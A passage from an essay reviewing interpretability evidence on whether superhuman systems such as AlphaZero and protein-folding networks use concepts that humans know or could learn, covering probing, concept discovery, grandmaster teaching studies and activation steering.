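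Convergence supports the view that superhuman systems use familiar concepts, but only if human concepts are among those they converge on. People are most likely to share a concept with a machine if they have observed the same things and had a reason to summarize them in the same way. This is plausible for dogs and temperature, but less plausible for a pattern that appears only across millions of protein sequences, more than any biologist could read in a lifetime.

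The natural abstraction hypothesis is therefore compatible with the tendency claim, but it gives some reason to doubt the ungraspability claim, because a natural concept shows up in separate parts of the world, which gives a teacher more ways to demonstrate it. The imaginary grouping of blood samples was ungraspable partly because no set of a few hundred measurements revealed it, so it would fail the redundancy condition for parts that small. But redundancy alone doesn't make a concept teachable, since each part might reveal it only through a calculation too long for a person to do.

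Some direct evidence suggests that this convergence includes people. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming and extends it to the human brain, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge on. Wentworth and Lorell also point to the many human concepts found in networks. But researchers mostly look for concepts they can name, and many of these networks learned from human writing. Comparing experts' concepts with those of a system that learned without human examples would provide better evidence. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, but its corner sequences show only that it chose the same moves as people, and it may have chosen them for different reasons.

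## Whether chess players can learn what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed after AlphaGo Zero, allows a closer comparison with human experts because researchers have examined its activations as well as its moves. It learned chess only by playing against itself, yet it beat top players and the strongest earlier engines. Any human concept in its network therefore can't have been copied from human play or writing, and AlphaZero has no need to store one just to predict what people will say.

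AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position, gives each possible move a probability and forecasts the result of the game. The search uses the network to explore many lines of play before AlphaZero moves.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested the network for ideas that chess players already have. One co-author, Vladimir Kramnik, was world champion from 2000 to 2007. The team trained linear probes for the parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation function and for 116 concepts they programmed themselves. They trained each probe on at least 50,000 positions and repeated this for every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

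The probes recovered many concepts well, though not perfectly, including material, whether the player is in check and whether they can capture the enemy queen. Scores for many concepts stayed low until about 32,000 training steps out of a million and then rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically climbed through the first ten or so of the 20 layers and then levelled off or fell.

A probe shows only that information is present, so McGrath and colleagues also fitted a weighted sum of human concepts to the network's own forecasts. With piece counts alone, the weights ended up close to the values players give the pieces. Material mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces move) gained much of their weight only after about 32,000 steps. Kramnik saw a similar order in the games before he knew these results. The version from step 32,000 evaluated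 material much better than the one from step 16,000 and won all 100 games between them. The version from step 64,000 was better still, mainly because it evaluated king safety more accurately.

This supports the idea that the game itself makes some concepts useful to any strong player, though AlphaZero arrived at them differently from humans. Early human players nearly always opened with the same pawn move, and later generations added others. AlphaZero began by treating all 20 first moves alike and narrowed to a spread equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Its preferences also varied between training runs. In one standard opening, two runs gave about 90% of the probability to one reply, and two others gave over 85% to another. Many players today consider the two replies equally good, so the game may not determine such choices.

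The probes explained much less about the second half of the network. McGrath and colleagues suggest that those layers either select moves or compute something that wasn't on their list of concepts. They also split the activations into components without choosing concepts beforehand, and couldn't explain most of those in the later layers. Some of the unexplained components could represent familiar concepts that nobody had tried to match to them.

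### Finding a concept without a label

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked in the late layers of AlphaZero's network for concepts that players lack. They used AlphaZero's search instead of labels. For a given position, the search produces a best line of play and other lines with lower ratings. They assumed that some concept explained the difference in ratings, and looked for a direction in the activations that would separate the best line from a lower-rated one at every step.

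Let *z*⁺ₜ be the activations at step *t* of the best line and *z*⁻ₜ those at the same step of a worse line. The direction *v* must satisfy *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Among the directions that satisfy these conditions, they chose the one whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. This tends to set most weights to zero, which fits their view that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant.

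Suppose a network has only three activations and each line has two steps. The best line gives (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 2, 2), while the worse line gives (1, 1, 3) and then (2, 2, 1). Subtracting the worse line from the best gives (2, 0, −1) and (2, 0, 1). The best line must score at least 1 higher along the direction *v* at each step, since otherwise a direction made of zeros would pass. The smallest solution is *v* = (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first activation. Finding *v* is a convex optimisation problem, so any solution better than all its neighbours is also the best overall, and a computer can find it reliably.

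One of the layers searched has 16,384 activations. With so many weights to adjust, a direction can easily meet the conditions for one position by chance, so the findings depend heavily on how the researchers filtered the candidates.

### The two filters

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each candidate, Schut and colleagues collected positions where the same direction separated AlphaZero's best line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the finished version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

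The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions could reconstruct it more accurately than the same number of directions from the grandmasters' games, however many of each they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

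AlphaZero's games also covered slightly more independent directions than human games in one late layer of its network (8,269 against 7,857). Schut and colleagues treat this as a sign of extra concepts, but the games might just contain more varied positions. They reply that the raw boards show no such difference (728 directions against 730). That count depends on which pieces stand on which squares, though, so it could miss new arrangements of the same pieces.

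The novelty filter also compares games rather than what players know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely play it because it is too risky or takes too long to calculate. A concept that passes the filter is unusual in human play, but players may already understand it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, players tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

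An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but one solved only one more puzzle than before. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small, because a net gain of 11 puzzles spread over eight rises and two falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figure. Even that overstates the certainty, because there were only four players and results from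 the same player aren't independent.

A bigger problem is that no comparison group studied other puzzles. The players may have learned that the obvious move was usually wrong, or that AlphaZero tends to play quiet moves whose benefit comes much later. Either lesson would raise their scores even if they learned no particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but answer that players at this level already look for hidden ideas routinely.

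The networks in the first filter did have a comparison group, which trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students that trained on examples of a concept learned it faster than that group, but they also did better on random positions. The examples therefore taught the networks something general as well as the concept, and they could have done the same for the grandmasters. A better experiment would teach each player one set of concepts and test them on that set and another. If players were learning the concepts themselves, they should improve more on the set they had studied.

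### A bishop move and a queen move

Schut and colleagues describe one of the concepts in detail. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, encouraging Black to chase it away with a pawn move to h6, and then moved it back to e3. The detour matters several moves later, when White can give up the queen, worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight, together worth six. White then stands better because the pawn's move to h6 has exposed Black's king, whereas White would be losing with the pawn still on h7.

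In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moved the queen to d2, which looks like a minor improvement. In one of the lines this prepares for, White sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king, against the usual advice to keep the king sheltered. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but said that playing for the pawn sacrifice was "not natural".

The researchers say the concept seems to use tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to gain a long-term advantage or prevent the opponent's plans, often by moving pieces to better squares. They acknowledge that the link between the two puzzles may not be immediately clear and that their description may not capture the concept fully. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of the four puzzles before studying it and two of the four new ones afterwards.

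Every part of the description is familiar to chess players, including provoked weaknesses, sacrifices and piece placement. Schut and colleagues say that many of their concepts combine known ideas in ways that go against human principles. They use "superhuman knowledge" for both new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge and knowledge that people don't have, so their results weren't meant to distinguish new combinations of known ideas from new concepts.

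Still, the combination may be more than a one-off. The same direction in the activations fitted AlphaZero's preferences in many positions, which is some evidence that the network stores and reuses the distinction. Steering along that direction would test this more directly. If the network does reuse the distinction, the short description above may be too vague to count as a translation, since a player who read it wouldn't know when to move the bishop to g5. The concept would then be new but teachable, though two puzzles out of four are weak evidence that it can be taught.

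### Whether late layers are alien

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) study a different network and draw a bolder conclusion, that its late layers hold "alien" representations. The network has 270 million weights and plays at about grandmaster level without search. They probed it for six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, where a pawn protects a knight deep in enemy territory. In the early layers, the probes were right up to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy for most concepts had fallen to between 50% and 65%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

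The probes show that these six concepts become harder to read, but not what replaces them. The network's final task is to judge a move. Once an early layer has used an outpost to work out that a knight move is strong, the later layers may need only that judgment. McGrath and colleagues found a likely example in AlphaZero. Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which adjusts for particular combinations of pieces, was readable in early layers but not in the last layer of the network's main part. The score also had almost no weight in AlphaZero's forecasts, so losing it would have changed them little.

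Lomasov and colleagues describe the network as becoming less human as it becomes more capable, but they compared layers of a single trained network. Layers 2 and 15 both contribute to the same move, so neither is a better player than the other. Deeper layers also aren't necessarily less human. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies Maia-3, a network trained to imitate people, including their mistakes. Deeper layers contributed more when Maia-3 imitated stronger players, much as human players plan further ahead when they gain expertise.

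Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Probes trained on standard chess lost between 1 and 12 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the concept and the type of probe. The researchers infer that the network memorises patterns without understanding principles. But the probes may have learned to rely on details that accompany a concept in standard chess, so they could fail on unfamiliar positions even if the network's concept still works. The network's own play is better evidence for memorisation, because it falls close to amateur level in Chess960. Since the network plays standard chess at grandmaster level, neither result can establish what a system needs to play beyond that level.

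### How far named ideas go

Another approach is to ask how well ideas that people can state account for an engine's choices. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write motifs, short programs that answer yes or no about a position, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". The researchers took 100 positions from master-level games and let Stockfish 18 play on after its best move and after a weaker one. A good motif should be true where the advantage remains, and false both where it is missing and where a later mistake has lost it. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across these three groups.

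When the researchers asked for motifs directly, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1%. It often picked out incidental details, such as a queen on a particular square. They then had it build a set of general motifs, limited to those more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. Choosing from this set raised its score to 29.6%, the highest of the eight models.

The 30% score is not the share of Stockfish's choices that named ideas explain, because a program that flipped a coin for every position would average about 35% on this scoring rule. Positions that grow from the same starting point resemble one another, so a motif often gives the same answer for most of them and fails at least one group badly. When Press and Golubev used the correct answers to pick the best of all the models' chosen motifs for each position, the score rose to 66%. Using the answers inflates that figure,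 but the increase shows that much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right named idea. They also scored each motif separately, whereas a player weighs several at once. Unnamed concepts could account for some of the unexplained choices, but these results give no direct evidence of any.

### Passing a machine's strategy on

A concept can join human vocabulary only if people can pass it on without the machine. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this with 1,155 people recruited online and a puzzle much simpler than chess. Players made ten moves through a network of nodes, gaining or losing points with each link they took. Players who always took the best available link could earn at most 2,000 points, while those who accepted three losses of 50 points could reach links worth 400 each and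 earn up to 2,650.

The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three machines that had learned the better strategy took part in the first generation. People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, watched that player's moves and tried to copy them. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

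Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 groups that had started with machines, people in every later generation used it. In the other six, it spread to people for a while and then died out. Across the 15 groups, about 30% to 50% of people in each later generation described the strategy in writing, although their descriptions weren't passed on. These people had therefore learned a rule they could state, and they applied it to networks they had never seen.

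"Take early losses to reach bigger gains" is an old idea in familiar words, so the experiment shows that people can preserve a machine's recombination of familiar ideas, but it doesn't test whether they can learn a concept they lacked. Brinkmann and colleagues designed the puzzle so that the strategy would be hard to find but easy to pass on. In their pilot studies, people couldn't learn and pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. The limit may have been memory, as with the forced wins in endgame tablebases.

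Dharna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and others, which found that human Go players had improved since AlphaGo, as they broke away from traditional strategies. The study's sample was much larger than four grandmasters. But players can improve by adopting better moves or questioning old rules, so we can't tell from their improvement whether they acquired new concepts.

### Which claims chess supports

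Tablebases and the older version of Stockfish had already shown that superhuman competence doesn't require concepts outside human vocabulary. AlphaZero's success by another route doesn't change that, because a requirement would have to hold for every system.

Chess moderately supports the tendency claim. AlphaZero learned many familiar concepts by itself, but its late layers also contain directions that recur across positions, help to train another network and are poorly represented in human games, which is roughly what the claim predicts. It is unclear how many of these directions are distinct concepts and how many are unusual weightings of familiar ideas. Even if all 13 that the grandmasters studied are distinct concepts, nobody has shown that AlphaZero's advantage over people comes from them. The network plays at a superhuman level when combined with a search that examines far more positions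 than any player can.

Chess doesn't support the claim that some concepts are beyond human understanding, but the grandmaster study wasn't designed to find such concepts. It kept only the candidates that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, and discarded the other 97.6% before any player saw them. Some of those were probably familiar ideas or accidents of a single position, but this filter would also have removed any concepts that humans couldn't understand. The grandmasters still missed more than half of the new puzzles, but their study was limited and they couldn't question AlphaZero about its lines, so their mistakes don't show that more teaching would have failed.

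## Whether protein-folding networks use concepts biologists know

Few people play chess well enough to judge whether one of AlphaZero's concepts is new. Proteins are another test case, where researchers can compare a network's features with the large vocabulary biologists have built over decades of naming the parts of proteins.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. The chain folds into a shape that depends mainly on the order of its residues. Two common local shapes are the helix, where the chain coils, and the hairpin, where it doubles back and runs alongside itself.

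### What AlphaFold2 does

DeepMind released AlphaFold2 in 2021. Before it predicts a protein's structure, a search program collects the protein's evolutionary relatives, which are similar sequences from other organisms. These help because, as *Starting at Go* explains, residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as it evolves. If residue 12 has a positive charge and residue 40 a negative one in some species, and the charges are reversed in others, the two residues probably touch, even though 27 other residues lie between them in the chain.

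The network stores activations for the related sequences and for every pair of residues. A protein with 100 residues has a pair table of 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, each a list of numbers. A sequence of 48 blocks refines the table, and a final module turns it into coordinates in space. The network then takes its prediction as input and repeats the process a few times.

AlphaFold2 is superhuman at predicting protein structures. In the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published, it scored 244.0 on a summed measure of accuracy, while the second-placed team scored 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. The other teams were experts using the best software they could build, since nobody can work out a whole structure by eye. Biologists still judge predictions against structures measured in the laboratory.

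### Turning helices into hairpins

*Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how three networks predict a protein's local shape. OpenFold reimplements AlphaFold2, so findings about it probably apply to the original too. Boltz-1 follows the design of the later AlphaFold 3. Both use the sequences of related proteins. ESMFold uses only the protein's own sequence, which a language model trained on protein sequences first converts into activations. All three networks refine one set of activations for single residues and another for pairs of residues.

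The researchers used activation patching, which means copying activations from the network's run on one protein into its run on another. For example, they replaced the activations for a stretch of 15 to 20 residues in a "target" protein, which had two helices joined by a turn, with those from a "donor" protein that had a hairpin. They then checked whether the network predicted a hairpin there. They also did the reverse. In about 10,000 such experiments on 200 target proteins, replacing both sets of activations in all 48 blocks produced the donor's shape about 40% of the time.

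The researchers then repeated the roughly 4,000 successful swaps in one block at a time. Copying the single-residue activations worked mainly in the first eight blocks and best in the first, where it succeeded in about 40% of these cases, or 16% of all the original pairings. Copying the pair activations began to work around block 25 and worked best near block 35 in ESMFold and OpenFold. Early blocks therefore seem to move information from single residues into the pair table, and later blocks seem to work mostly from the table. When the researchers cut the path from the residue activations to the table in roughly the first ten blocks, copied residue activations no longer changed the table.

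### Charge and distance

Lu and colleagues tested whether the information moving into the table includes electric charge. Opposite charges on facing strands often help hold a natural hairpin together. The researchers averaged the activations for positively charged residues and subtracted the average for negatively charged ones to get a "charge direction". They then steered one helix of a target towards positive charge and the other towards negative.

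This produced hairpins in all three networks, mostly when the researchers steered early blocks. As a check, they steered both strands of existing hairpins in ESMFold towards the same charge. The predicted strands moved about 10 ångströms (a millionth of a millimetre) further apart, as expected, because like charges repel. Stronger steering had a larger effect.

Linear probes on the pair table predicted the distance between two residues with an R² that was low in the first block and about 0.9 in the late blocks of all three networks. An R² of 0 matches always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect predictions. Steering pairs of residues towards a distance of 5.5 ångströms, typical for facing residues in a hairpin, also produced hairpins, and worked best in the middle and late blocks. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) also reports steering Boltz-1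 to change the mix of local shapes in its predictions.

The distance result is less surprising. A folding network has to output coordinates, which determine every distance, so its last blocks almost have to contain distances in some form. A charge direction is also easy to find in a network that tracks which amino acid is where. The charge steering is better evidence that the network uses the concept, because it changed the predicted shape in the way expected from the physics of charge.

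But steering towards positive charge also makes a residue's activations more like those for lysine or arginine, which often sit opposite negatively charged residues in natural hairpins. A network that had learned only which residues usually face each other could respond the same way. So the experiment shows that the networks use a distinction very close to charge, but not that they have learned how charges attract and repel.

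The distance result may also depend on how researchers measure it. In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) predicted distance from AlphaFold 3's pair activations with an R² of only 0.47, or 0.50 when they added information about neighbouring residues. The network's design probably doesn't explain the gap, since Boltz-1 has a similar design. The two teams used different proteins and trained their probes differently. Feldman and Skolnick suggest that AlphaFold 3 may store some properties in a form that linear probes can't read, but the non-linear methods they tried did about as well as the linear ones.

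### Exchanging activations between networks

Lu and colleagues also tested whether one network's activations could substitute for another's. They fitted separate linear maps from the pair activations of OpenFold and Boltz-1 to those of ESMFold, without using any information about helices or hairpins. In later blocks, R² reached about 0.9 for the map from OpenFold and about 0.75 for the map from Boltz-1. When they shuffled the data so that the pairs no longer corresponded, R² fell to nearly zero.

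They then patched the converted activations into ESMFold. At the best block, ESMFold's own donor activations produced the donor's shape about 22% of the time, compared with about 15% for converted OpenFold activations and about 10% for converted Boltz-1 activations. As with swaps within a single network, these worked only in late blocks.

This is better evidence of convergence than a similarity score, because one network could make some use of what another had computed. It fits the view that the world determines which concepts are useful. However, all three networks learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins and have similar folding blocks, which could also explain the convergence. The late pair activations also contain distances, and a hairpin might appear after a swap even if the conversion preserved only the distances and lost any less familiar information.

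The study covers only helices and hairpins, within stretches of 12 to 25 residues. Much of the difficulty in predicting a protein's structure is in placing parts that are far apart in the chain, and Lu and colleagues say this might require different mechanisms. The networks' confidence scores for the altered structures were also low, and some of those structures had overlapping atoms or broken chains.

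### How many features match known biology

Lu and colleagues chose in advance to look for charge and distance, but sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose concepts beforehand. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) trained one on the language model that ESMFold uses. They compared the autoencoder's 20,480 features with 476 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts label the known parts of proteins.

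To match a concept, a feature needed an F1 score above 0.5. This score combines the share of the feature's activations that fall in regions labelled with the concept and the share of those regions in which it activates. For example, a feature would score exactly 0.5 for zinc fingers, small structures that often bind DNA, if half the residues that activated it were in zinc fingers and it activated in half of all zinc fingers. By this fairly loose standard, 233 of the 476 concepts (48.9%) had a matching feature. The share was 75% for domains, which are large units that often fold independently, but only 16% for short motifs.

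These are shares of known concepts, not of features. The researchers found 2,677 matches between a feature and a concept. Even if every match involved a different feature, about 87% of the 20,480 features would have matched no known concept.

A feature that matches no Swiss-Prot label may still represent something biologists know, because Swiss-Prot labels only some of the things they can name. Some features may also be by-products of the autoencoder. The researchers found one feature by its correlation with hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water. Steering it increased the water-accessible surface of a predicted myoglobin structure by 31.5%.

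Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1, also predicts how strongly a small molecule, or ligand, binds to a protein. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to rebuild Boltz-2's single-residue and pair activations. They found matching features for 24% to 29% of known concepts when they scored individual residues, and for 50% to 53% when they scored whole protein-ligand complexes.

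The researchers could account for about half of the variation in Boltz-2's predicted binding strengths with 291 of the 16,384 features. Most of the ten most influential features in each of the two layers they studied were active on ligands. They couldn't match these to concepts because the databases have few labels for parts of ligands. The unmatched features are therefore among those most closely tied to the predictions, though nobody has steered them to test whether the predictions depend on them. A chemist might also recognise many of them straight away.

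*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) reports a closer match with known concepts in ESMFold's folding blocks. A language model labelled the features, and the study classes 91% of the pair representation as geometric. The researchers then traced how the labelled features influence one another, and known biochemistry supported about 73% of the links. The other 27% could be mistakes or unknown biochemistry. The labels are weaker evidence than the links, because labelling tends to favour the nearest familiar word.

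Two other studies didn't look for features that match known biological concepts, so they don't report what share do. Hayes and Krishnan (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, ran AlphaFold2's own weights in OpenFold's software and switched off one component at a time for 154 proteins. They measured the effect with TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match and above 0.5 when two structures have the same overall fold.

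The network's attention components let one part of the stored data draw on others. The most important one compares related sequences at each position. When all the other attention components were removed, the median loss was only 0.089. But other kinds of component were still running, and removing either of two simpler layers caused a loss of more than 0.75. The study shows that the network relies heavily on evolutionary relatives, but it doesn't identify which concepts the network forms from them.

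Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, shrank and slightly smoothed AlphaFold2's weights, and the predicted structures unfolded. In the protein ubiquitin, contacts between residues broke in the same order as in decades of laboratory experiments, although nobody had trained the network to predict that order. Random changes to the weights of the same size produced only broken chains.

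The other two proteins gave no such match. KaiB can switch between two folds, and none of the five versions of AlphaFold2 predicted the fold that the network normally misses. For α-synuclein, which has no fixed shape, the five versions gave five different results. Mehta calls the weights a "representation of protein folding that no human has written down", which would be true of any trained network, including one that used only familiar concepts.

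### Physics, co-evolution or remembered structures

Before AlphaFold2, researchers either simulated the forces between atoms or inferred a protein's shape from its evolutionary history. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that both approaches usually fell far short of experimental accuracy. AlphaFold2 learned from known structures and takes related sequences as input, so it could succeed by remembering structures, detecting patterns of co-evolution, or applying some physics it has learned.

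A protein tends to settle into the shape with the lowest energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold2 had learned a form of this physics, an approximate energy function that scores how well a sequence fits a shape. In their view, it needed related sequences only to find the right region among a vast number of possible shapes. This resembles a chess engine, with the related sequences guiding the search and the learned function evaluating what it finds.

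To test the idea, they gave AlphaFold2 a protein's sequence without any related sequences, together with a candidate structure. They hid the candidate's sequence and most of its side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids. They scored each candidate by AlphaFold2's confidence and by how closely its output matched the candidate. For 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each, the rank correlation between this score and the candidates' true quality averaged 0.925. The energy function in Rosetta, a program that experts designed largely around physical forces, achieved 0.760. AlphaFold2's predictions were poor when it had neither a candidate nor related sequences, with an average TM-score of 0.408.

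The method also beat every other entry at ranking candidate structures from the 2020 CASP contest. None of the candidates were AlphaFold2's own predictions, because they came from automatic servers and DeepMind had entered AlphaFold2 as a human team.

AlphaFold2 can assess a structure without using co-evolutionary information from related sequences. Chemistry World's *The algorithm may have learnt about energy landscapes* points out that "energy" here can mean any function the network optimises, not necessarily the physical quantity. Such a function could rank correct structures highly because it approximates the forces between atoms, or because it reflects which arrangements of residues are common in known proteins.

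### Tests on altered proteins

A model that follows physics should predict a different structure when a protein's sequence is severely disrupted. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced residues in 200 proteins with the most disruptive alternatives, such as large water-loving residues in place of small water-avoiding ones. With 40% of residues replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for single-chain proteins. ESMFold, which uses no related sequences, changed its predictions after far fewer replacements.

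The researchers didn't make the altered proteins, so nobody knows what shape each would take. But it seems unlikely that most would keep their fold after so much deliberate damage.

AlphaFold 3's confidence scores were also higher when its training data contained a protein of similar shape. For single-chain proteins, confidence had a correlation of 0.39 with similarity of shape and 0.03 with similarity of sequence. Feldman and colleagues see this as a sign that the network relies on memorized structures. But a correlation of 0.39 means that similarity of shape accounts for only about 15% of the variation in confidence, and common shapes may simply be easier to predict.

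In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and two similar networks by altering the site where an enzyme binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They first swapped all 11 amino acids that hold ATP in place for glycine, the smallest amino acid. All four networks still put ATP in the same position. This error may be smaller than it looks, because in a physical simulation ATP stayed bound 42% of the time after the change, compared with 61% before.

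The networks' errors on the other changes are harder to excuse. When the researchers filled the site with bulky phenylalanine residues, ATP never stayed bound in the simulation, but two networks still placed it entirely inside the site and the other two kept it nearby. The researchers also replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the positively charged site should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule only partly out, even at the highest charge, and the other two hardly moved it.

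Related sequences may explain much of this insensitivity. A database search for an altered protein will probably still find the same relatives, so most of the network's input stays the same. A network may also have a concept of charge but give it too little weight when other evidence conflicts with it. This would explain why Boltz-1 responded to charge steering in Lu and colleagues' experiments but barely reacts to a ligand with the wrong charge.

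### Why a few relatives are enough

The networks also do more than infer which residues touch from co-evolution. Feldman and Skolnick found that without related sequences, AlphaFold 3's average TM-score fell from 0.94 to 0.54. But with just five related sequences, each 30–60% identical to the protein's, its predictions were close to those it made with the full set (an average TM-score of 0.88 between the two). Unrelated sequences didn't help, and nearly identical ones helped very little.

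Five sequences are far too few to show which residues change together. Suppose a protein has 100 residues, and each has a 50% chance of differing in each of the five relatives, independently of the others. Any two residues then have a 1 in 32 chance of changing in exactly the same relatives. There are 4,950 pairs, so about 155 would match by chance.

Most of the information must therefore come from what AlphaFold 3 learned in training. Feldman and Skolnick compare it to a fold-recognition system, which identifies the known fold that a new sequence most likely has. Their results were much the same for proteins whose sequences were unlike any in the training data. AlphaFold 3 could still be recalling folds from training in those cases, because proteins with very different sequences can have the same fold.

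If the networks had learned physics, their activations should also help predict other physical properties. *When Does Structure Help?* (Chauhan, 2026) compared AlphaFold2's activations with those of a protein language model. The language model better predicted binding strength (a correlation of 0.45 with measured values, against 0.31) and better identified the more flexible residues in a protein. AlphaFold2 was slightly better at finding sites that influence distant parts of a protein, but its results were barely better than chance and the test covered only 47 proteins. The comparison may underrate AlphaFold2 because Chauhan ran it without related sequences, a condition in which AlphaFold 3's activations lose much of their organisation.

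These studies suggest that AlphaFold 3 relies mainly on a learned link between patterns in related sequences and known kinds of shape, and is somewhat sensitive to physical properties such as charge. The evidence for AlphaFold2 is less complete. ESMFold responds more to mutations, which shows that the balance between learned patterns and physical properties differs between networks.

### What the familiar parts explain

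Energy, co-evolution and folds are all part of human vocabulary, so neither answer to the question about physics would settle whether the networks have concepts that biologists lack. Any unfamiliar concepts are more likely to be in the details, such as which combinations of residues across a few distant relatives indicate a particular fold. AlphaFold 3 must store a lot of such knowledge to work with only five relatives. Some of it may consist of distinctions that the network reuses and nobody has named, like many of a chess master's patterns.

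The studies show that folding networks contain many familiar concepts and that some of these affect their predictions. This counts against the idea that the networks work in wholly alien terms, but it is weaker evidence that familiar concepts are all they need. Biologists also know about charge and distance but have never been able to predict structures this well. The networks' advantage could come from weighing thousands of familiar clues at once, as the recombination view suggests, or from clues that nobody has recognised. The results also do little to test Christiano and colleagues' guess that a network able to explain its folds would take far more compute to train, since the studies explain only fragments of a prediction.

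Parsan and colleagues' method could provide a more direct test. They replaced the activations that ESMFold receives with versions rebuilt from the autoencoder's features. On 17 test proteins, the average error was 3.2 ångströms, compared with 3.1 for the ordinary network, and 8 to 32 active features at a time were enough for reasonable predictions. Researchers could repeat this using only features that biologists can label. If the predictions stayed accurate, familiar concepts would be enough for that part of the network. If they got much worse, the unlabelled features would matter, and researchers could then test whether biologists can learn to recognise them.

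## Scientific models that found variables without names

Folding networks contain thousands of unlabeled features, and researchers have investigated few of them. In some other sciences, researchers have tried to work out what an accurate model was tracking. Four such investigations concern a swinging pendulum, photographs of the eye, DNA in blood and the orbits of planets. Only the eye model clearly does something that experts can't.

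### Four variables for a double pendulum

A double pendulum is one arm hanging from the end of another. Physicists describe its state with four numbers: the angle of each arm and how fast each angle is changing. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a program could find four variables from video.

Each video frame consisted of 49,152 numbers. A network received two frames at a time, because a single frame doesn't show speed, and compressed them into a shorter list of numbers that it used to predict the next two frames. The researchers then estimated how many independent variables the list contained by treating each list as a point and counting how many other points lay near it. Doubling the distance takes in about 2² = 4 times as many neighbours if two variables describe the points, and about 2⁴ = 16 times as many if four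 do. A second network compressed the list to the estimated number of variables.

The program estimated that the double pendulum has 4.7 variables, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). The researchers rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. This gave the correct answer, four, but it relied on a little of the physics that the program was supposed to do without.

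Two of the four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, and found no good match. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but not the same ones.

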